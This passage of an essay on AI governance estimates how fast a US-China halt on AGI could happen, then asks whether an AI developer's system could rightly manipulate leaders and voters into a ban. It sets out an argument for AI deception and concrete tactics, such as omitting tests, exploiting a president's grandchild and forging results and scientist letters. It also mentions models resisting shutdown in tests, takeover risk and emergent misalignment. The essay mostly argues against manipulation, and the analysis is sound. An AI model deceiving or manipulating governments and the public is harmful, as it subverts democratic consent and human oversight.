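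The best case is very optimistic, because it assumes that each step goes about as fast as it ever has. If each of the five steps independently had a one in three chance of going that fast, the chance that all five would is about 1 in 250. The chances wouldn't be independent, however, because two badly frightened governments would hurry through every step and two suspicious ones would delay every step.

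### What AI could shorten

AI could help most with the early steps. It can design and run experiments, draft a treaty in an afternoon, compare thousands of possible terms and answer a minister's objections at any hour. If it made the first three steps of the best case ten times as fast, they would take about ten days instead of three and a half months. The whole process would still take more than six months, because ratification and inspections alone take six.

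Aligned AI could also save a lot of time in negotiations that stall over a technical question. The test ban talks dragged on partly because seismologists couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and a better method would have left fewer inspections to argue about. An AI that found a convincing way to check a data center from outside could shorten the worst-case timeline by years.

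But faster analysis would have done little to shorten much of the delay in 2026. An AI could have drafted the June order in a minute, and Trump would still have had doubts about signing it. China's ministries could have asked an AI whom to send to the talks, but they would probably have wanted to argue about it themselves because the choice affected which ministry would have influence. American elections happen on fixed dates. Senators can approve a treaty quickly, as they did in 1963, but only if two thirds of them support it.

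Trust builds slowly because it comes from watching what the other side does over time. A government that has kept its word for a month hasn't shown much, however good its AI is. Setting up inspections also takes physical work, such as making recorders, flying engineers to data centers and letting each side take the other's equipment apart. AI could plan this work well, and robots may eventually do some of it, but neither side would want the other's AI to install the equipment unwatched. Anthropic described a similar mismatch when it announced Mythos, warning that defending the world's computer systems might take years while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

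### Starting before AGI exists

People who favor open argument could reply that persuasion can begin years before the first AGI, as MIRI's has, and that any step governments finish by then no longer has to fit in the window. If governments were already convinced and had agreed on terms, only ratification and inspections would remain, which would take six months in the best case.

The most convincing evidence tends to come late. Nobody could have shown officials a model like Mythos in 2023. A demonstration of an AI that can resist its operators may finally persuade a government to halt, but by the time such an AI exists, other developers may be only months from building their own. Governments could therefore hear warnings for years and still not decide whether to halt until those few months.

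Both points are right, and they apply to different steps. A government won't halt AI until it is convinced, but it can prepare for a halt before then by registering its chips, training inspectors and negotiating a treaty that it hopes never to use. The ozone negotiators had a general treaty ready when the alarming measurements appeared, and the diplomats in Moscow in 1963 could draw on almost five years of earlier discussion. Preparing costs far less than a ban would, and it gets the slowest work done before a halt becomes urgent.

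In his case for slowing down early, Christiano doubts that current ways of assessing and governing AI risk would let people notice in time that things were going wrong. A late warning may never come, or the people who receive it may not recognize it.

### How much time is left

Christiano opened his lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also quotes him seeing "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months." In longer remarks quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he doesn't predict a date but says it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. His main reason is that AI is doing a growing share of AI development, which could suddenly make progress much faster.

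Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, also thinks that enormous changes may come within months. He had begun to think so before the interview, but he gives Christiano's opinion considerable weight, so their forecasts are not fully independent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and announces that the company has already met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern." Such goals are partly advertising, but the date is easier to take seriously because OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

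Google DeepMind was more skeptical in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By late November, though, the lab's chief was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will transform economies over decades because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. This is a good argument about the economy, but a laboratory could build a dangerous AI long before most businesses had learned to use the previous one.

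Suppose the first AGI arrives in March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. Adding Yudkowsky's window puts the deadline between June 2028 and March 2030, about 18 to 39 months after December 2026. The best-case timetable would easily meet even the earlier date. A treaty that moved at the pace of the ozone agreement, which took 43 months from the discovery of the ozone hole to entry into force, would miss even the later one. If AGI is six months away and the window lasts three months, the best-case timetable would miss the nine-month deadline by two weeks unless inspections began before ratification. If the change takes decades, even the worst-case timetable would be fast enough.

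### Rehearsing a halt

Washington and Beijing don't need to agree to a ban to find out how fast they can act. They could test the incident channel with a false alert and see whether a qualified person answers within hours. They could also rehearse a halt by each suspending its largest training runs for a week and letting the other's inspectors confirm that the chips are off.

To complete a real halt within three months, the two governments would have to register their largest data centers beforehand and agree on which test results would make them both stop. After an alarm, they might need 30 days to repeat the test, 14 for the leaders to decide, one to issue the orders and 30 for inspectors to check the data centers. That comes to 75 days, about two weeks less than the shortest window. If a rehearsal took a year, or either government refused to hold one, it would be hard to believe they could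 complete a real halt in three months.

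## Whether manipulating people to avert catastrophe is acceptable

If open argument takes years and the leading developer has three months, the people who run its AI may want it to manipulate leaders and voters into accepting a ban on unsafe AGI. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, and preventing human extinction is about as good a reason for it as anyone could have. It is much harder to show that an AI developer should decide when that reason applies, or that manipulation would work better than honesty.

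### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. An AI persuades a president by giving reasons that the president can examine and reject. It would be coercing the president if it threatened to cut off the country's electricity unless the president signed a ban, because the president would understand the situation but have no acceptable alternative. Manipulation instead interferes with the president's judgment.

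There is less agreement about what kind of interference manipulation is. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also be misdirected to something that matters little to the choice. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) focuses on secrecy. It defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, and treats the damage to their autonomy as more serious than any money they lose.

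These definitions sometimes give different answers. Suppose an aide secretly arranges for the president to keep coming across true articles about AI accidents. The influence is hidden, but the president's beliefs become more accurate. A guilt trip is easy to notice, yet *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists it among the tactics people ordinarily call manipulative. Noggle has since widened his definition to cover pressure that gets people to act against their better judgment.

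Deception means causing someone to believe something false. Manipulators often deceive people, but they can also use only true statements, by choosing which ones to make and when.

An AI could manipulate people without anyone planning it. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer disregards whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Researchers have trained AI to pick whichever reply will persuade the listener most, and by Klenk's standard such an AI is manipulative even if everything it writes is true.

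### Five ways to argue for a ban

Suppose a developer's AI has run 20 tests on a new model, and in three of them the model tried to stop its operators from shutting it down. The AI puts the chance that the next model will cause a catastrophe at 15%. It could argue to the president for a ban in any of these ways:

| What the AI does | Does it distort the president's judgment? | Is the influence hidden? |
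|---|---|---|
| Presents all 20 tests, its 15% estimate and the best case against a ban | No | No |
| Says that it is an advocate, then argues only for the ban | Not much, if the president allows for it | No |
| Poses as a neutral adviser and mentions only the three alarming tests | Yes | Yes |
| Learns that the president worries about a sick grandchild, and keeps bringing the talk back to children | Perhaps | Yes |
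| Invents a fourth alarming test and writes fake letters from scientists to support it | Yes | Yes |

Open advocacy is normal in politics and in court, where a judge knows that each lawyer will leave things out. The same omissions would mislead a president who thinks the AI is neutral. Selective omission is probably the most tempting kind of manipulation for an honest developer, because every sentence would be true and the staff could tell themselves that they had only kept the briefing short.

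The appeal to emotion is the hardest case to classify. Fear is appropriate when everyone might die, and a president who felt none would arguably be judging the situation badly. The encyclopedia notes that graphic pictures of what smoking does to people are not obviously manipulative, even if they tell smokers nothing new. So the AI may mention that a catastrophe would kill children. But the illness of the president's grandchild has no bearing on the facts about AI, and the AI acts wrongly if it brings up that child because the fear is the easiest to exploit, and conceals that it did so.

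The political theorist Keith Dowding suggests a stricter rule, under which persuaders should appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. A developer worried about extinction could still tell a labor leader that a ban would protect jobs, but only if it believed this and considered it a reason for a ban. It is unclear what the rule would mean for an AI, which may not share anyone's emotions.

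### The case for manipulation

The encyclopedia gives the example of a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. If an interrogator can manipulate her into revealing where it is, it seems wrong to forbid him to do so, though it would still be better for him to get the answer honestly if he could. On this view, manipulation always counts against an action, but a great enough good can outweigh it. If saving a city is a great enough good, then saving everyone is too.

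A calculation of expected lives saved favors manipulation even when the benefit looks tiny. Suppose there is a 15% chance of extinction unless governments agree to a ban that would prevent it, and manipulation would raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point. With 8.3 billion people alive, manipulation would save more than 12 million lives on average, not counting people not yet born. The people the AI deceived would lose their say in one decision, but they would be more likely to survive, and many might be grateful if they ever found out. Anyone willing to melt every AI chip in the world to stop unsafe AGI should find lying for the same purpose easier to accept.

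A defender of manipulation can add that other developers may not be honest. If less scrupulous companies use their own AIs to manipulate the president into letting them keep building AGI, the honest developer will have avoided manipulating anyone but failed to prevent catastrophe.

This argument doesn't require the view that only consequences matter. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but threshold deontologists think such acts become permissible once enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has objected that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If it were 1,000 lives, for example, an act forbidden to save 999 people would be permissible to save 1,000. But extinction would be above any threshold that anyone has seriously proposed, so this objection matters little here.

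The political theorist Michael Walzer defends a similar exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He holds that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency," when the danger is imminent and defeat would be a disaster worse than losing an ordinary war. He thought Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities while it faced the Nazis alone and had no other way to strike at them. If an emergency can excuse bombing a city, it can presumably excuse deceiving a president, which is a much smaller wrong.

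### What the emergency argument leaves out

Walzer's exception is narrower than it sounds. He thought Britain's emergency had passed by about mid-1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were both in the war, and that most of the bombing came later and was wrong. The exception also applies only when nothing else will work. In late 2026, senators have serious AI bills in front of them and Washington and Beijing have agreed to a regular dialogue, so it would be hard to claim that open argument has already failed. And Walzer granted the exception to political communities fighting for their survival, whose leaders answer for what they do, which does not describe a private company.

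Threshold deontology has a related difficulty with probability. A bomb that will certainly kill a city is above the threshold, but it is less clear how to treat a 1% chance that everyone will die, which equals 83 million deaths on average. If that is enough to suspend the rule against manipulation, the rule will hardly ever apply, because people can make the same kind of argument about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or losing the AI race to a dictatorship. If only near certainty is enough, nobody could invoke the exception for AI yet, since even Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover within a year falls far short of that.

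The terrorist in the example has also forfeited some of her claim to honest treatment by trying to murder people. A president who hesitates to ban AI has done nothing like that, and neither have the voters.

### Respect and consent

Many philosophers think manipulation wrongs people even when it benefits them. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers," so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators turn people's own ability to reason against them. He thinks this holds even when the manipulator wants only what is good for the other person, because the manipulator still takes over that person's choice.

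Sarah Buss disagrees, pointing out that manipulated people still make their own choices and that much of ordinary life, including courtship, involves manipulation that nobody minds. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only if it violates some other right. Both may be right about private life, but that doesn't help the developer much, because a president decides on behalf of a whole country. Voters chose that person to weigh the evidence and can vote them out for weighing it badly. If an AI has secretly determined the president's decision through manipulation, voters will hold the wrong party responsible.

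Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient manipulated into agreeing to an operation has not validly consented, even if the operation was a good idea. Similarly, a country manipulated into banning AGI would have agreed to a drastic measure on the basis of false or selectively presented information about the danger.

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed that before telling a lie, people should ask whether they could defend it publicly to reasonable people, including those they mean to deceive. They can disclose the policy behind a lie even if the lie itself has to stay secret. Police departments, for example, can openly defend using unmarked cars without announcing where the cars are.

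The corresponding policy would let AI developers deceive the government and the public whenever they are convinced that the alternative is extinction. A reasonable public would probably reject it. Bok observed that liars tend to overrate the good their lies will do and overlook the damage to trust, and the public could not tell which developers had judged correctly. The public might accept a narrower policy. People already accept that governments keep secrets and mislead enemies in wartime, and a legislature could in theory authorize some deception in an AI emergency, though it would be strange for it to authorize a company to deceive the legislature itself.

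The same policy would permit deception by people who want the opposite outcome. Someone who sincerely believed that a pause would lead to a permanent Chinese dictatorship over the world would have an equally strong reason to manipulate the president into racing. The president would then be hearing from two AIs that were both lying to protect humanity, and would learn very little from either.

### The unilateralist's curse

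Even if manipulation were sometimes right, a group could be wrong about when. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that when several well-meaning groups can each take some step alone, the most mistaken of them is likely to take it.

Suppose ten groups each have an AI that could manipulate governments, and that manipulation would do more harm than good. If each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it must act, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.9^10, or about 35%. There is therefore about a 65% chance that at least one of them acts. To bring that down to 10%, each group would need an error rate of only about 1%.

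This assumes the groups make mistakes independently. In practice they read the same papers and hire from the same pool, so they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the true figure would be lower than 65%. If they always agreed, it would be 10%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that a group should give weight to what the others have decided. If the ten groups acted only when at least six of them favored it, the chance of a mistaken manipulation would fall from 65% to about 1 in 6,800. The rule would rarely prevent action in a real emergency if the groups were good at recognizing one. If each had an 80% chance of recognizing it, at least six would agree about 97% of the time.

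However, consulting others works badly for a secret plan. If a group asked nine competitors whether it should deceive the president, the president would soon hear about it. The groups could openly agree on a joint warning, which would give them most of the protection from one another's mistakes, but they would then be using open argument instead of deception.

An honest group can also be wrong, and ten groups issuing warnings will produce some false alarms. But other people can check an honest warning and reject it. If a group successfully deceives everyone who might have corrected it, its mistake is likely to last.

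### What could go wrong

Somebody might discover the manipulation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. The community's Russian operators had built a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The investigation began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered the rest. OpenAI looks for any deceptive attempt to influence politics that hides who is behind it, which would include a secret campaign for an AI ban.

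Insiders might also expose a deception. If 30 people know about it and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in any given year, the chance that it comes out is 45% within one year and 84% within three. Many people at AI companies already speak publicly about their employers' conduct, so 2% may be too low.

Exposing the manipulation would discredit true warnings too. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British government told the public that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. An official inquiry later found that it had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified, though many of the officials probably believed the weapons existed. In 2013, after a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in Syria, Parliament voted against a military response. The prime minister, David Cameron, said that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. Whether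 or not Parliament made the right choice, an accurate warning had become harder to believe. People who fear AI may have time for only one serious attempt to persuade governments.

The AI would be a danger to its owners as well. To make it good at manipulation, they would have to reward it for getting people to believe things regardless of the truth, and then rely on what it told them. The damage might also spread to its other behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling users, it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Training in manipulation might not have the same effect, but a developer that wants an aligned AI has good reason not to test this on its most capable model.

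Finally, a ban won by deceit may not last. The AI would have to deceive each new president, and one who discovered the deception might lift the ban even if the danger was real. Article 49 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets a state treat its consent to a treaty as invalid if another negotiating state's fraud led it to sign. Beijing could use this against a treaty it had signed because of evidence faked by an American government.

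### How the public judges AI that campaigns

Bok's test depends on what reasonable people would accept, and there is some evidence about that for milder forms of influence. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them and read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The campaign's stated aim was either only to inform them or to change their mind. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

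| Judgment | Effect of persuading instead of informing (US, UK) | Effect of using AI instead of a human (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| The outreach is acceptable | −0.50, −0.57 | −0.58, −0.55 |
| It threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87, +0.79 | +0.19, +0.27 |
| It has a positive impact | −0.30, −0.31 | −0.44, −0.31 |
| I would avoid such campaigns in future | +0.42, +0.56 | +0.38, +0.50 |
| I think worse of the organization | +0.38, +0.40 | +0.55, +0.48 |
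| I would take part | No clear effect, −0.23 | No clear effect in either country |

Most of these effects are modest, at around a third of the usual spread in people's answers, but consistent. People disliked AI outreach even when it was open about being AI and only offered information. Persuasion mainly made people feel that their freedom was under threat, while the use of AI mainly made the outreach seem improper and the organization behind it look worse. People didn't object to persuasive AI any more than the two separate effects would predict, though the researchers had expected them to.

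The most awkward result for a campaign against AGI is that people who already thought AI was risky objected more strongly than others to campaigns that used AI. They were also more inclined to think worse of the organization and avoid such campaigns in future. Since these people are the most likely to support a ban, an AI developer that sent them a chatbot to argue for one might lose some of its natural allies, even if the chatbot was completely honest.

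Participants in this survey did not judge covert manipulation. They imagined a conversation about ordinary political issues rather than having one, and some might accept more from an AI trying to prevent extinction. Still, if open persuasion by an AI makes people trust an organization less, they would probably react worse to learning that an AI had deceived them.

### What the rules allow

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass people's reasoning. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not create false impressions through selective framing. If Claude is reluctant to disclose how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*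 quotes part of Anthropic's explanation that honesty matters even more for Claude than for people because society will need to trust what increasingly capable AIs tell it.

Of the five ways of arguing, this would allow the balanced briefing and the open advocacy. It would rule out the edited briefing, the invented test and the focus on the sick grandchild, though not a plain statement that children would die. Anthropic stops just short of making honesty an absolute rule, so a defender of manipulation could argue for an exception. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has some specialized models that don't fully fit it. A developer with similar rules could therefore build a different model for manipulation.

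OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises not to let anyone use the company's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic life. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these values, honesty, includes being truthful about uncertainty, and another, supporting human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

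*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the document's red lines unchanged, including the promise about manipulation. It also quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose." The model may point out consequences that people have overlooked and help them think again, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This rejects the defense that manipulation is acceptable because people would have agreed to a ban if they had understood the danger. OpenAI had said in March that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

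Companies write these rules for themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause training. The rules would still make a secret plan harder to carry out. A model trained to follow them might refuse to help, and more staff would have to know about the plan to retrain it. Any of them could object or leak it.

Legal limits on manipulation are less complete. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A developer could argue that stopping AGI prevents harm, but people who lost their businesses as a result might argue that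 it harmed them. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and it would not normally cover an American company's conversations with an American president.

American law has no general ban on manipulation by AI, but knowingly making an important false statement to the federal government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A developer that gave the White House an invented test result would probably be breaking that law. A briefing that was true but misleadingly selective might not break it, depending on what the developer had a duty to disclose.

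### If manipulation gains little

The case for manipulation depends on its working better than honesty, and the experiments so far give little support for this. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions far less than one open conversation did, and telling an AI to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

If manipulation would work only slightly better than honesty, it isn't worth much risk of being exposed. Suppose honest argument has a 10% chance of producing a ban, while manipulation has a 12% chance if it stays secret and a 2% chance if somebody exposes it. Manipulation is then the worse choice whenever the chance of exposure is above 20%. The chance would be higher than that for most realistic plans, so even a developer who cared only about preventing extinction should usually be honest.

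This doesn't settle the matter, because no researcher has tested whether a forged safety report would persuade a president, and one might work very well. A future AI could also become much better at manipulation without becoming much better at honest argument, since the good reasons for a ban are limited but there are perhaps many ways to exploit a person's fears.

If that happened, and there was no time left to persuade anyone honestly, the moral disagreement would return. Someone who counts only consequences would tell the lie, and so would most threshold deontologists if they were confident enough of the danger. A critic who cares mainly about consent could object that a company has no right to make this choice for everyone, even if it is correct. Other critics would accept the lie in principle but doubt that any real group could know it was in that situation, because many people have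 been equally sure of a coming catastrophe and been wrong.

They would also disagree about whether to build a manipulative AI before an emergency. A defender has reason to build one early and keep it in reserve, because training it might take longer than the emergency allowed. A critic would object that building it creates most of the danger, for an emergency that may never come. Critch objects to labs even planning "social sabotage" against their competitors, and a hidden AI built to deceive governments would alarm both the governments and those competitors at least as much as such plans would.
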